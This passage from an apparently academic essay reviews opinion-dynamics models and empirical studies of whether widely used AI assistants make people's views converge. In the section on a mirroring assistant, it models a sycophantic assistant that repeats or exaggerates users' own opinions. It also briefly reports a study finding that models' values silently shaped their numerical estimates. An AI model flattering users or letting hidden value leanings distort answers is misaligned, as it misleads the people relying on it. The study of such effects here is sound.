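Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global assistant with two local ones. The model now has two topics, and each group has first-hand knowledge of only one. For example, one district might know about its hospitals and the other about its labour market. Each local assistant covers one topic and trains only on the opinions of the group that knows it. That group relies on the assistant more than the other group does. The global assistant trains on everyone's opinions and uses the same training weights for both topics.

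They prove that local assistants make the final opinion more accurate on both topics than conversation alone. Replacing them with a global assistant makes it less accurate on at least one topic. The table continues the example with ρ = 0.5. People's reliance is 0.2 on the global assistant and on their own group's local assistant, and 0.1 on the other group's. A score of 1 means the final opinion is based only on the informed group's knowledge.

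| Arrangement | Topic the majority knows | Topic the minority knows |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.737 | 0.263 |
| Global assistant, training weight 2/3 on the majority | 0.710 | 0.290 |
| Two local assistants | 0.828 | 0.481 |

Two assumptions in the model favour local assistants. First, the global assistant must use the same training weights for both topics, so its two scores always add up to 1, and whatever it gains on one topic it loses on the other. The theorem would not apply to a general-purpose assistant that drew mainly on nurses for questions about hospitals and on employers for questions about jobs. Second, the model places uninformed people at 0 instead of giving them no opinion, so their ignorance counts as evidence in every average.

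Even with local assistants, everyone ends up with the same opinion on each topic, so the theorem also doesn't show that local assistants keep views diverse. They only bring the shared opinion closer to what the informed group knows. Questions of values may have no true answer to approach, so for them a smaller learning gap is not obviously an improvement, though the weights still show whose views prevail.

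### Retraining when people keep a preferred style

In *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) model writing style, meaning an author's habits of vocabulary, sentence construction and connecting phrases. They assume that people remain attached to the style they started with. They state that their analysis concerns linguistic form, not content, reasoning or perspective, so the results apply to values only by analogy. The same equations would describe opinions if people adopted an assistant's positions as they adopt its phrasing in the model, but the model gives no evidence that they do.

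A style in this model is a list of how often an author uses various features, and the formulas treat each feature separately, so we can again think of it as a number. Author i has a permanent preferred style sᵢ and drifts toward a mixture of that style and the assistant's:

xᵢ = λsᵢ + (1−λ)a

(Thejaswi and colleagues use λ for conformity, the opposite quantity.) Authors don't read each other's texts, so they influence one another only through the assistant, and only if it retrains on those texts.

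If the assistant's style is fixed and everyone has the same λ, two authors settle at λ(sᵢ − sₖ) apart. Suppose the assistant instead retrains on a weighted average of what the authors write. It stops changing when its style equals that average:

a = Σᵢ τᵢxᵢ = λ Σᵢ τᵢsᵢ + (1−λ)a

Solving for a gives Σᵢ τᵢsᵢ, the weighted average of the authors' preferred styles. Subtracting one author's style from another's still cancels a, so the authors remain λ(sᵢ − sₖ) apart. For example, if five authors prefer styles of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and λ = 0.3, they settle at 6.6, 7.2, 7.8, 8.4 and 9.0 with an assistant fixed at 9. With an assistant that retrains on all five equally, they settle at 3.8, 4.4, 5.0, 5.6 and 6.2. The standard deviation is 0.85 in both cases. Retraining changes the style authors converge toward from the developer's choice to their own average, without changing how much they converge.

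The result requires everyone to conform equally. Suppose a stubborn author prefers 2 (λ = 0.8) and a compliant author prefers 8 (λ = 0.2). With an assistant fixed at 9, they end up 5.4 apart. An assistant that retrains on both authors settles at 3.2, close to the stubborn author, because the compliant author mostly returns what the assistant supplied. The authors then end up 1.9 apart. If the fixed assistant were at 0 instead, both authors would end up at 1.6, and retraining would widen the difference. So when some people conform more than others, retraining can widen or narrow the spread, and the people who resist the assistant most have the greatest influence on the norm.

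In simulations with 100 authors who differed in conformity, a retrained assistant lowered diversity more than a fixed one did. Part of that difference may come from the measure of diversity, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which depends on where styles lie as well as how far apart they are.

Personalization changes the spread even when conformity is equal. Let each author have a separate copy of the assistant, and let γ be the share of its new training data that comes from that author, with the rest coming from the whole population. Each copy settles at γxᵢ + (1−γ)P, where P is the population's average style. Substituting this for a in the first formula and subtracting gives

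xᵢ − xₖ = (sᵢ − sₖ) × λ / [1 − γ(1−λ)]

With λ = 0.3, authors keep 30% of their original differences when the assistant isn't personalized (γ = 0), 46% at γ = 0.5, and all of them when it is fully personalized (γ = 1). A fully personalized assistant ends up writing exactly as its user prefers to write, so the user can conform to it without departing from their own preferences. In the simulations, diversity after 200 steps was about 0.06 without personalization and 0.17 with full personalization.

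### A platform that predicts each person's opinion

In that model, a personalized assistant preserves all differences because people never influence each other directly. When people also talk among themselves, a system that reflects each person's own views back to them can bring their views closer together. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) proves this for a platform that recommends content. Its model repeats three steps.

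1. The platform shows each person content that matches fᵢ, its prediction of their opinion. The person's starting opinion becomes yᵢ = (1−β)sᵢ + βfᵢ, where sᵢ is their original conviction and β is their reliance on the platform.
2. People talk. They follow Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, with yᵢ in place of the original conviction.
3. The platform observes everyone's new opinion and makes it the next prediction, so fᵢ = xᵢ.

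The platform promotes no view, and its predictions exactly match the opinions people last expressed. The main theorem assumes that everyone is connected, directly or through others, and that each person gives some weight to their starting opinion and some to their contacts' opinions. As everyone's reliance on the platform approaches 1, opinions approach consensus, whatever people's original convictions were, even though the same people would go on disagreeing without the platform.

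The effect is easiest to see by following the difference between two opinions. Let D be the original difference and c the fraction of it that conversation alone would leave. Once the loop has settled, the remaining difference d satisfies

d = c[(1−β)D + βd], so d = D × c(1−β) / (1−cβ)

The table applies this formula to three of the cases that came up with the fixed adviser, all with λ = 0.3.

| Reliance on the platform (β) | Inside a well-mixed group | Between groups that give each other a fifth of their attention | Between isolated groups |
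|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 1 |

The predicting platform has almost the opposite effect of a fixed adviser. It narrows differences within a group, but not between groups that never talk to each other. It also leaves the average unchanged if everyone has the same number of contacts, is equally stubborn and relies equally on the platform. It narrows differences because its predictions carry the last round's compromise into the next round, where it replaces part of each person's original conviction. At β = 1 it replaces all of that conviction, and people keep compromising until they agree.

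In such a network, people whose convictions differ never agree completely as long as their reliance on the assistant, β, is below 1. Higher reliance also makes the loop slower to settle. A moderate β of 0.5 lowers the differences inside a group from 0.30 to 0.18 of their original size.

A platform with data on only some people's opinions can link people who have no contact with each other. *How predictions drive consensus* (Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, ELLIS Institute Tübingen) gives the example of a shopper who views five products and buys a laptop. A stranger who views the same five products the next day will probably be recommended that laptop. In the paper's model, the platform has the opinions of a connected part of the population and predicts their average for everyone else. If everyone relies on the platform completely, the whole population reaches consensus, even when the people whose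 opinions it can't observe ignore their contacts. An assistant that has no information about a new user and gives a typical answer is in a similar position.

The loop also amplifies deliberate interference. Suppose 100 people who all listen to one another hold the opinion 0, and the platform keeps showing one of them content that favors another position. If nearly all the others have a reliance of 0.9 instead of 0, the population's average opinion ends up about six and a half times as far from 0. Even a person who never uses the platform changes their opinion.

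Wu and colleagues ran simulations that started from ratings of one restaurant by 1,789 Yelp users and attitudes to smoking from 2,163 profiles on the social network Pokec. They tried perfect prediction, a simple average and two statistical methods that estimated some people's opinions from their profiles. In the Yelp simulation with β = 1, the spread of opinions fell to about zero under all four. The simulated users gave their contacts a weight of about 0.9, so they were much less stubborn than the people in the table. Only the starting opinions and the networks were real, so the simulations test how well the mathematical results hold with imperfect predictions and uneven networks, not whether people behave this way.

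The platform in this model is a recommender, not a chatbot. An assistant that remembered what a user said last week and answered in line with it would have the same role if its answers drew the user toward those views.

### How much each result depends on conviction

| Model | Attachment to one's starting point | Direct influence of other people | Differences in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | None | Yes | None, with or without the assistant |
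| Thejaswi and colleagues | Permanent | No | Some remain; retraining doesn't change them if conformity is equal |
| Wu and colleagues | Permanent, but reliance on the platform weakens it | Yes | Some remain, fewer as reliance rises |

We can test how much the results of Acemoglu and colleagues depend on their assumption by giving the people in their example some stubbornness. Let the majority's conviction be 1 and the minority's 0, with λ = 0.3, β = 0.2 and a training weight of 2/3 on the majority. The groups no longer agree and settle at about 0.83 and 0.43, a gap of 0.40, compared with 0.44 without the assistant. An assistant with a fixed position would leave the same gap of 0.40, because the assistant's position, fixed or not, cancels out when we subtract one group's position from the other's.

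The speed of updating also stops affecting the long-run outcome. Once the assistant has settled, a = ρa + (1−ρ) Σⱼ τⱼxⱼ, which simplifies to a = Σⱼ τⱼxⱼ for any ρ below 1. Speed then determines only how long the population takes to settle. In the original model, people's first estimates enter once and then fade, so the outcome depends on how much of them the assistant retains. If people keep returning to their own convictions, that information never disappears. The threshold on updating speed therefore applies to questions on which people readily give up their initial views, which is more plausible for a fact they have looked up than for a value they have held for years.

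*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes an assistant that pulls users toward a target based on their own past values. This works much like stubbornness, except that the target moves as the assistant updates. The effect therefore depends on how far back the assistant's memory reaches. If the platform in the model by Wu and colleagues kept showing people their original convictions instead of their latest opinions, yᵢ would always equal sᵢ, and differences inside a well-mixed group would stay at 0.30 of their original size, however much people relied on the platform.

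## Models in which a common source leaves or creates disagreement

In a model with a fixed adviser, everyone who gives the assistant some weight moves part of the way toward its position, however far away they start. The fifth premise of the argument for convergence is that no equally strong force pulls people apart, which seems to refer to forces other than the assistant. Older models, many written with television and newspapers in mind, show that a widely heard source can fail to produce agreement even without such a force, because it doesn't influence some people. In other models, the source itself drives people apart.

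### People who heed only views near their own

In models of bounded confidence, people ignore any opinion that differs from their own by more than a fixed distance, ε (epsilon). Two standard rules describe how opinions change. Under the rule of Deffuant and colleagues, two people meet at random, and if their opinions lie within ε of each other, both move closer. Under the rule of Hegselmann and Krause, in each round everyone replaces their opinion with the plain average of all opinions within ε of it, including their own.

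Both rules produce agreement when ε is large and separate camps when it is small. Stauffer, in *Sociophysics Simulations II*, reports that on a scale from 0 to 10, complete consensus requires an ε of about 2 under Hegselmann and Krause's rule and 5 under Deffuant's. Pineda and Buendía (2014), in *Mass media and heterogeneous bounds of confidence in continuous opinion dynamics*, put the threshold for Deffuant's rule at about 2.7. The two figures for Deffuant's rule may differ because tiny groups near the ends of the scale can remain after nearly everyone else has agreed.

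*Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders, and other constant signals* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2015) adds a source that never changes its position and is heard only by people whose positions are within a distance ε of it. The source's intensity is how many people it counts as when those people average the positions they hear. Suppose five people start at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, ε is 3.5, and an assistant is fixed at 9.

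| Intensity of the assistant | Final positions | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Counts as one person | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Counts as three people | 3.7, 3.7, 3.7, 9, 9 | 5.8 | 2.6 |

The person at 5 can't hear the assistant, which is 4 points away, and is influenced by it only through the person at 7. If the assistant counts as three people, the person at 7 moves to 8 in the first round. After the second round, the person who started at 5 is at 4.5 and the person who started at 7 is at 8.1, so they are 3.6 points apart and stop listening to each other. The three people on the lower side agree among themselves and never hear from the others again. If the assistant counts as only one person, the person at 7 moves to 7.5 in the first round and stays within range of the person who started at 5. By the fifth round, everyone is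 within the assistant's range.

Hegselmann (2014), in *Bounded Confidence, Radical Groups, and Charismatic Leaders*, found the same reversal in simulations with 50 people and a source whose opinion was at nine tenths of the scale. For some values of ε, a weak source won over nobody, a stronger one won over everybody, and a still stronger one won over fewer people. Hegselmann ran each combination of settings only once, with evenly spaced starting opinions, and warns that the even spacing could hide effects of the uneven clustering in real populations.

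Conversation can greatly extend a source's reach. In Pineda and Buendía's simulations, when people heard only a source at the end of the scale and not each other, the share of people it attracted was ε divided by the length of the scale. With an ε of 3.5 on a scale of length 10, it would attract 35 percent of the population, and the rest would stay where they started. When people also talked to each other, the source generally attracted a majority more often if the population mixed open-minded and closed-minded people. Closed-minded people near the source stayed close to it and helped pull the others toward it.

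All this assumes that the source tells everyone the same thing. If an assistant instead always gave each user an answer up to 3 points closer to 9 than the user's own view, it would stay within range of all five people in the example and eventually bring them all to 9. Adapting answers to each user can therefore help an assistant produce agreement, if it adapts them to move everyone toward the same view.

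### A strong message in Axelrod's model of culture

Robert Axelrod's model, published in 1997, represents a person by a list of F features, such as religion or taste in music, each with q possible traits. People sit on a grid. At each step one of them meets a neighbour, and the probability that they interact equals the share of features on which they already agree. If they interact, the first person copies the neighbour's trait on one feature where they differ. People with no trait in common never interact, so different cultures can persist side by side even though every interaction makes two people more alike.

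Shibanai, Yasuno and Ishiguro added mass media to the model in 2001, as an extra neighbour that everyone can interact with, and found that this could increase diversity. González-Avella, Cosenza and Tucci (2005), in *Nonequilibrium transition induced by mass media in a model for social influence*, worked out when this happens. They simulated 2,500 people with 10 features and 35 possible traits per feature. Without media, everyone ended up with the same culture, and adding a weak, fixed message made that shared culture match the message. But when people turned to the message on more than about 5 percent of occasions, the population broke up into many cultures.

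*The media effect in Axelrod's model explained* (Peres and Fontanari, 2011) gives a simple explanation for the puzzle. The message can't influence anyone who shares no trait with it. If there are F features with q possible traits each, and traits are random at the start, a share (1 − 1/q)^F of the population begins out of reach. That is 33 percent with five features and five traits, and 75 percent for the 2,500 people above. These people come within reach only if a neighbour passes on one of the message's traits. A strong message quickly converts the people it can reach and takes up attention that would otherwise go to neighbours, so more of the others remain out of reach.

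"Diversity" here mostly means a large majority with scattered exceptions. In Peres and Fontanari's simulations with five features and five traits, the largest culture was always the message's own. It outnumbered all the others combined, and those averaged about three people each. Their earlier paper, *Mass media destabilizes the cultural homogeneous regime in Axelrod's model* (2009), showed that even an extremely weak message prevents complete uniformity in a very large population. But by the curve they fitted in 2011, only about 0.2 percent of people remain outside the main culture when 5 percent of encounters are with the message. An almost uniform population of millions would therefore still contain thousands of cultures.

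*Information feedback and mass media effects in cultural dynamics* (2007) reports that a weak message can also reduce diversity in populations with so many possible traits that they would otherwise stay divided. The effects were similar whether the message was fixed or reflected the population's own culture, as a retrained assistant's answers might. In *Local versus global interactions in nonequilibrium transitions*, messages that varied with the local culture produced more uniformity than a single message broadcast to everyone.

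The model probably overstates how many people an assistant would fail to reach. A general-purpose assistant can discuss almost any subject in the user's own terms, so few users would have nothing in common with it. People who refuse to use one are more like those the model treats as out of reach, but users around them could still pass on what the assistant said.

### One unyielding source or two opposed ones

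The voter model covers questions with two possible answers. At each step, one person adopts the answer of a randomly chosen contact, so nobody can take a position in between. If everyone can change their answer, any finite connected population eventually agrees. If one member is a zealot, who never changes, the population can settle only on the zealot's answer, because in any other state somebody may still switch.

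The reach of a single zealot's influence depends on how people are connected. In *Does a single zealot affect an infinite group of voters?*, Mobilia (2003) proved that a zealot in an infinite population on a grid eventually converts everyone in one or two dimensions, but that its influence fades with distance in three or more. Distance would not weaken the influence of an assistant that everyone consults directly. In the model of *Opinion Dynamics with Memory Loss and Communication Delays* (2026), a single bot shifts a network only if its strength exceeds a threshold, whatever the pattern of connections. Competing bots can cancel each other exactly under certain conditions.

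Two opposed zealots are enough to prevent lasting agreement. *On the Role of Zealotry in the Voter Model* (Mobilia, Petersen and Redner, 2007) showed that the average split matches the ratio of zealots on the two sides, and that the size of the swings around it depends on the number of zealots, not on population size. By the paper's formula, 51 zealots on each side keep support for either answer within about 5 percentage points of an even split most of the time, whether the population is 10,000 or ten million. With one zealot on each side, every split is equally likely.

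Rival assistants that give opposite answers can take the place of the zealots. Suppose that each time people reconsider, they adopt assistant A's answer with probability β_A, assistant B's with probability β_B, and otherwise the answer of a random member of the population. The share p who hold A's answer settles where

p = β_A + (1−β_A−β_B)p, so p = β_A / (β_A + β_B)

If people turn to source A on 8 percent of occasions and to source B on 2 percent, four fifths of them hold A's answer in the long run. At 40 and 10 percent, the split would be the same, but the population would reach it sooner. If B disappeared, everyone would end up agreeing with A. In this model, even a small rival preserves a minority whose size is proportional to the rival's share of consultations.

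That protection depends on people being unable to compromise. Under DeGroot's averaging rule, if everyone consults both assistants with the same weights, people all end up agreeing on a point between the two. With A at 9, B at 1 and the weights above, that point is 7.4. Competition between the assistants then moves the point of agreement but doesn't prevent agreement unless the assistants have different audiences.

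Stubborn participants can also block agreement without persuading the others. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) simulated populations of language models that exchanged opinions. When a tenth of the participants were stubborn, the share of runs that ended in consensus fell from 91.4 to 70.4 percent for Qwen-7B and from 100 percent to zero for Llama, while the average opinion moved little. People may respond to stubbornness differently than language models do.

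### Moving away from a distrusted source

In the models described so far, the source fails to attract some people but repels nobody. In Baron's (2021) model, from *Consensus, polarisation and coexistence in a continuous opinion dynamics model*, people are drawn to the opposite side of the scale from anyone whose opinion they hold in contempt. A strong mixture of respect and contempt polarizes the population. If contempt predominates, people can instead agree on the midpoint, because whenever the population leans to one side, most people are drawn to the other.

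A small change to Friedkin and Johnsen's rule gives the effect of distrust in an assistant. Take two separate groups whose members all have convictions at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, with λ = 0.3 and an assistant at 9. One group trusts the assistant and gives it a weight of β = 0.2, so its average settles at 6.3, as before. The other moves away from the assistant with equal force, which amounts to a weight of −0.2:

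xᵢ = λsᵢ + (1−λ)[(1+β)m − βa]

Its average settles at

m = [λS − β(1−λ)a] / [λ − β(1−λ)] = 0.24/0.16 = 1.5

The groups start with identical convictions and end 4.8 points apart. The standard deviation across all ten people is 2.5, compared with 0.85 without the assistant. The distrustful group moves further than the trusting one because the push in this formula grows with distance, which may not be realistic. Letting all ten people mix freely reduces the gap to 1.1 points, and the overall average stays at 5.

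Repulsion between people can, however, help a source unite them. In *Mass media and repulsive interactions in continuous-opinion dynamics* (Vaz Martins, Pineda and Toral, 2010), people follow Deffuant's rule, except that some pairs move apart when they meet. The message repels nobody. Without repulsion between people, and with ε at a tenth of the scale, the population splits into camps, most of them out of the message's range. Once about 30 percent of pairs repel each other, the camps loosen, people move into range, and everyone can come to agree with the message if it is sent often enough.

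*Opinion dynamics: models, extensions and external effects* (2016) describes a model in which people tend to move toward a fixed source if they resemble it and away from it if they differ. In this model, extreme messages and heavy exposure won over fewer people than mild messages and light exposure.

Banisch and Shamon (2022) note in *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* that researchers dispute whether people move away from views they dislike, so it is uncertain how much weight these results deserve. Bounded-confidence models need only the weaker assumption that people disregard such views.

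### An assistant that mirrors its user

An assistant may also preserve disagreement by repeating the user's own view, as a sycophantic one does. Let κ (kappa) be the share of the answer that repeats the user's current opinion, while the rest reflects the assistant's fixed position a. The answer to person i is then κxᵢ + (1−κ)a. In a well-mixed group under Friedkin and Johnsen's rule, opinions settle where

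xᵢ = λsᵢ + (1−λ)[(1−β)m + β(κxᵢ + (1−κ)a)]

Subtracting the same equation for another member, k, removes m and a:

xᵢ − xₖ = λ(sᵢ − sₖ) + (1−λ)βκ(xᵢ − xₖ)

Collecting the terms in xᵢ − xₖ gives

xᵢ − xₖ = (sᵢ − sₖ) × λ / [1 − (1−λ)βκ]

With λ = 0.3, β = 0.2 and κ = 1, the fraction is 0.3/0.86, or 0.35, compared with 0.30 without the assistant. People stay slightly further apart because some of the attention they would have given to the group now goes to an assistant that repeats their own opinion. At β = 1 they would hear only their own opinions and keep all their original differences, as with the fully personalized models of style.

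For two isolated groups, averaging the first equation within each group and subtracting one average from the other gives

m₁ − m₂ = (S₁ − S₂) × λ / [λ + (1−λ)β(1−κ)]

When κ = 1 the fraction is 1, so the assistant does not narrow the gap. The table also includes groups that give each other a fifth of their social attention, and an assistant that exaggerates, with κ = 1.5, so that its answer is 1.5 times as far from a as the user's opinion is. All figures are fractions of the original differences, with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

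| Share of the answer that repeats the user's view (κ) | Inside a well-mixed group | Between groups in contact | Between isolated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.30 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 0 (fixed adviser) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| 1 (pure mirror) | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 (exaggerates) | 0.38 | 0.66 | 1.30 |

An assistant that only reflects users' views back to them leaves groups in contact further apart than they would be without it, because it takes up attention they would otherwise give each other. It can't push isolated groups further apart than their convictions already are, which only an assistant that exaggerates users' views can do.

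These results assume that the mirror replaces attention to other people. If people instead shift a tenth of their total weight from their own convictions to the mirror, differences inside the group fall from 0.30 to 0.22 of their original size. Wu and colleagues' platform narrows differences in the same way. A sycophantic assistant could therefore preserve differences among people who use it instead of talking to others, but reduce them among people who rely on it instead of their own convictions.

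| Assumption | Predicted outcome when a common source is available |
|---|---|
| People ignore views far from their own | The source wins those within reach, directly or through others; a stronger source may win fewer |
| People who share no trait with the source can't hear it | One large culture that matches the source, with small exceptions |
| People copy one of two answers, and one source never changes | Everyone adopts the source's answer |
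| People copy one of two answers, and two sources disagree | A lasting split, in proportion to how often people consult each source |
| People average the positions of two sources that everyone uses equally | Agreement on a point between the two |
| Some people move away from the source | A gap between those who trust it and those who don't, widest if they rarely talk |
| The source repeats the user's view, in place of other people's | Differences persist; isolated groups keep their full gap |

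## Whether assistants give different people the same answer

No single assistant serves everyone in late 2026, but at least two have around a billion users. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap*, about one in seven people worldwide, and Alphabet said in October 2026 that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. We can't compare the two figures directly, because a monthly count includes people who opened the app only once that month, and we can't add them, because some people use both. The figures also don't show how many users ever ask a question that involves values.

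Because several assistants share the market, the argument's first premise holds only if they give similar answers. The second premise also requires each assistant to treat different users alike. Most studies of similarity address the first premise, because they give many models the same prompt. Real users, however, describe their own situations in their own words and often reveal what they hope to hear.

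### Identical prompts put to many models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 responses to each request from every model. They report results for 25 of the models in detail. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored pairs of lists for similarity, with 1 as the highest possible score. The average similarity among one model's 50 responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Responses from different models were nearly as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. For example, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from rival companies in China and the United States, used several identical phrases to advertise the same imaginary iPhone case.

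Whether a similarity score of 0.8 is high depends on the comparison. *Artificial Hivemind* compares it with the score for responses to unrelated requests, about 0.1, but any two sensible replies to the same request will share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, therefore looked at pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as one metaphor that compares time to a river and another that compares it to a thief. Those pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceed 0.8, compared with at least 61 percent of all same-request pairs in the original study. The original pairs are therefore still more similar than this baseline, exceeding 0.8 two to three times as often, but the gap is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

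Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the original study's best-known example, in which responses to a request for a metaphor about time appeared to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. Among 2,150 responses from the original models, 90 percent used the river and 3 percent used something related to weaving. The original description was wrong, but the responses were, if anything, more concentrated on one idea than it implied, with many rare alternatives. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may be reflecting a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers in a small pilot but set them aside because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

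*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asks models for one-word answers, so it can measure agreement without similarity scores. The study put 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models, in most cases eight times each. Oak made up 95 percent of the trees named. When asked for any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 percent of responses. Published records of the examples people give were available for 20 categories, and the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of them. Oak led just as strongly when Parikh dropped the one-word instruction, so the instruction doesn't explain the result. The 87 models from major companies were at least as uniform as the whole set, so small or obscure models don't explain it either.

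One-word answers about trees are weak evidence about values, and answers about virtues, the category closest to values, were among the least uniform. The most common virtue was honesty, which made up only 23 percent of answers. Even so, the census makes it seem less likely that competition alone produces variety. The most conformist models are mainstream assistants from the major companies, the ones most people use. Successive releases of GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen have become more conformist, while Claude's latest generation has become less so.

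### Where the similarity comes from

Developers first pretrain a model to predict the next word in a very large body of text, then train it on examples of instructions and good replies, and finally adjust it with ratings or other rewards. Many researchers have blamed the last stage for uniform answers, since it rewards whatever raters like best. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) compared successive stages of four open models and found that replies were already very similar after the training on instructions, before developers used any ratings.

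They then tested whether the instruction examples had caused the similarity. They trained a small pretrained model from Meta, Llama 3.1 8B, on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which concerned the topics in the test. The model still favoured one image for four of the five topics. They then added one new metaphor for each topic. If the added image was already the model's most common one, its share rose to between 48 and 92 percent, depending on the topic. If the added image was implausible, such as time as a sandwich, the model did not adopt it and still favoured time as a river. It took five to seven copies of the sandwich example to shift the model away from the river.

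Fortier and colleagues conclude that instruction training reveals and amplifies preferences the model acquired in pretraining. If so, companies that train models on much the same human text could end up with the same favourite answers without copying each other. The experiments cover small open models and a few metaphors, so it is uncertain how far the conclusion extends to advice. The favourites are not simply the most common words. Parikh estimates that choosing among the models' answers in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text would produce the leading answer 12 percent of the time on average, whereas the models gave it 63 percent of the time.

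### Arguments in public debates

Similarity among arguments is more relevant to values than similarity among metaphors, because opinions rest on reasons. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) collected 195 debates from the *New York Times* series Room for Debate, in which invited contributors each wrote a short essay on the same question. They gave the questions to five models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax) and used another model to extract each essay's main argument and judge which arguments overlapped. Two people who checked a sample agreed with its judgments of overlap 93 percent of the time.

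An argument counts as unique if no other argument in the same group substantially overlaps with it. Because larger groups offer more chances of a match, the measure is the expected share of unique arguments in a random draw of up to five. For example, if one contributor's argument matches that of exactly one of eight others, it has a 50 percent chance of being unique in a draw of five that includes it. On this measure, 65.3 percent of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 percent of the models'. In 61 longer debates from the *Boston Review*, the figures were 78.6 percent for humans and 18.4 percent for models.

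The question in one debate was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated the argument that people should maintain the hygiene that prevents disease but stop pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human contributors made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification, misunderstandings between cultures with different habits, and the futility of rigid control in suburban life.

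The comparison probably exaggerates the difference between models and ordinary people. Editors invite contributors to a debate partly because they disagree, so nine contributors will be more varied than nine neighbours. For the main comparison, Kim and colleagues also reduced each model's several essays to one representative argument, which removed any variety within the model. But the difference is so large that these choices are unlikely to account for all of it. When the researchers asked for diverse essays, a typical model produced only about half of the distinct arguments that humans had made, and all five models together produced 74 percent. Together, the models produced nearly every argument that several contributors shared, but only 68 percent of those that a single contributor had made.

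On questions with two clear sides, the models' essays also took a strong position less often than the human essays did, 63 percent of the time compared with 76 percent. The models' essays supported the proposition in 56 percent of cases, and the human essays did in 50 percent. So the models differ from human writers far more in the range of their arguments than in how often they support each side.

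### Factual claims and web search

A broader test comes from Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, who asked 27 systems about 155 topics, such as nuclear weapons, free speech and the Berlin Wall, with 200 differently worded prompts for each topic. They broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. If pᵢ is the share of all claims that make point i, the diversity of a system's claims is

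D = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

D is the number of equally common claims that would be as diverse as the actual mix. Two claims with equal shares give D = 2, but if one of them makes up 90 percent, D is 1.4.

Diversity rose over about three years of releases in every model family except Qwen. GPT-5, the most diverse model, had an average diversity of 2,621, while up to 40 pages from a Google search averaged 3,110, or 18.7 percent more. GPT-5 was therefore about 16 percent less diverse than the search results, although the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) puts the difference at 18.7 percent or more. Letting a model consult search results raised its estimated diversity from about 940 to 1,600. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones.

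These results don't contradict the growing conformity in Parikh's census. Models can cover more facts in a long reply than they used to and still pick the same favourite when forced to choose. Wright and colleagues also measured the range of claims within each system, so two systems could both score highly and still tell their users the same things. The search baseline describes what a population could find if its members read widely, which few people do for any one question. The study's most relevant finding on differences between countries comes from comparing the models' claims about eight countries' own figures and events with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English version significantly more for five of the countries and the local version more for none. People in different countries who ask in English may therefore get the version of their own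 history that English speakers know best.

### The values that assistants favour

Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, measured value leanings directly, using 5,728 dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. Each dilemma had two options, such as moving to a city for a more fulfilling life or staying in a small town for stability. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option, and two researchers accepted 92 percent of a sample of these labels. Grouping the labels produced four broad values that correspond closely to Schwartz's higher-order groups: exploration and growth (openness to change), security and stability (conservation), achievement and impact (self-enhancement), and benevolence and connection (self-transcendence).

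The researchers then asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose an option in each dilemma. They scored each value by how often the model chose it when it conflicted with each of the other three, averaged across those three rates. In all three models, benevolence and connection ranked last of the four values. Exploration and growth scored significantly higher than both benevolence and security, but not significantly higher than achievement. The weights varied with context, and the models gave security more weight and growth less in a forum for advice from women than in one about careers.

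The argument for convergence depends on a shared ranking of this kind, but the study did not record what people would choose in the same dilemmas. In many of these posts, the option that represents growth may simply have been the better one. The models also had to pick an option without giving reasons, whereas an assistant in ordinary use can discuss both and leave the choice to the user.

A model's values can also affect its answers to questions that have nothing to do with values. *Value Leakage* (2026) asked models to estimate a quantity and told them that money would go to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. It reports that the models' values silently shaped their answers. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a similar bias when models edited people's posts.

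### A shared preference for what already exists

Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested chatbots for another leaning, toward the status quo. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), which describes their journal article, they wrote 24 policy dilemmas and varied the size of the trade-off in each from 1 to 100 percent. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. In one dilemma, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1 percent. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause but advised keeping it when it was already policy.

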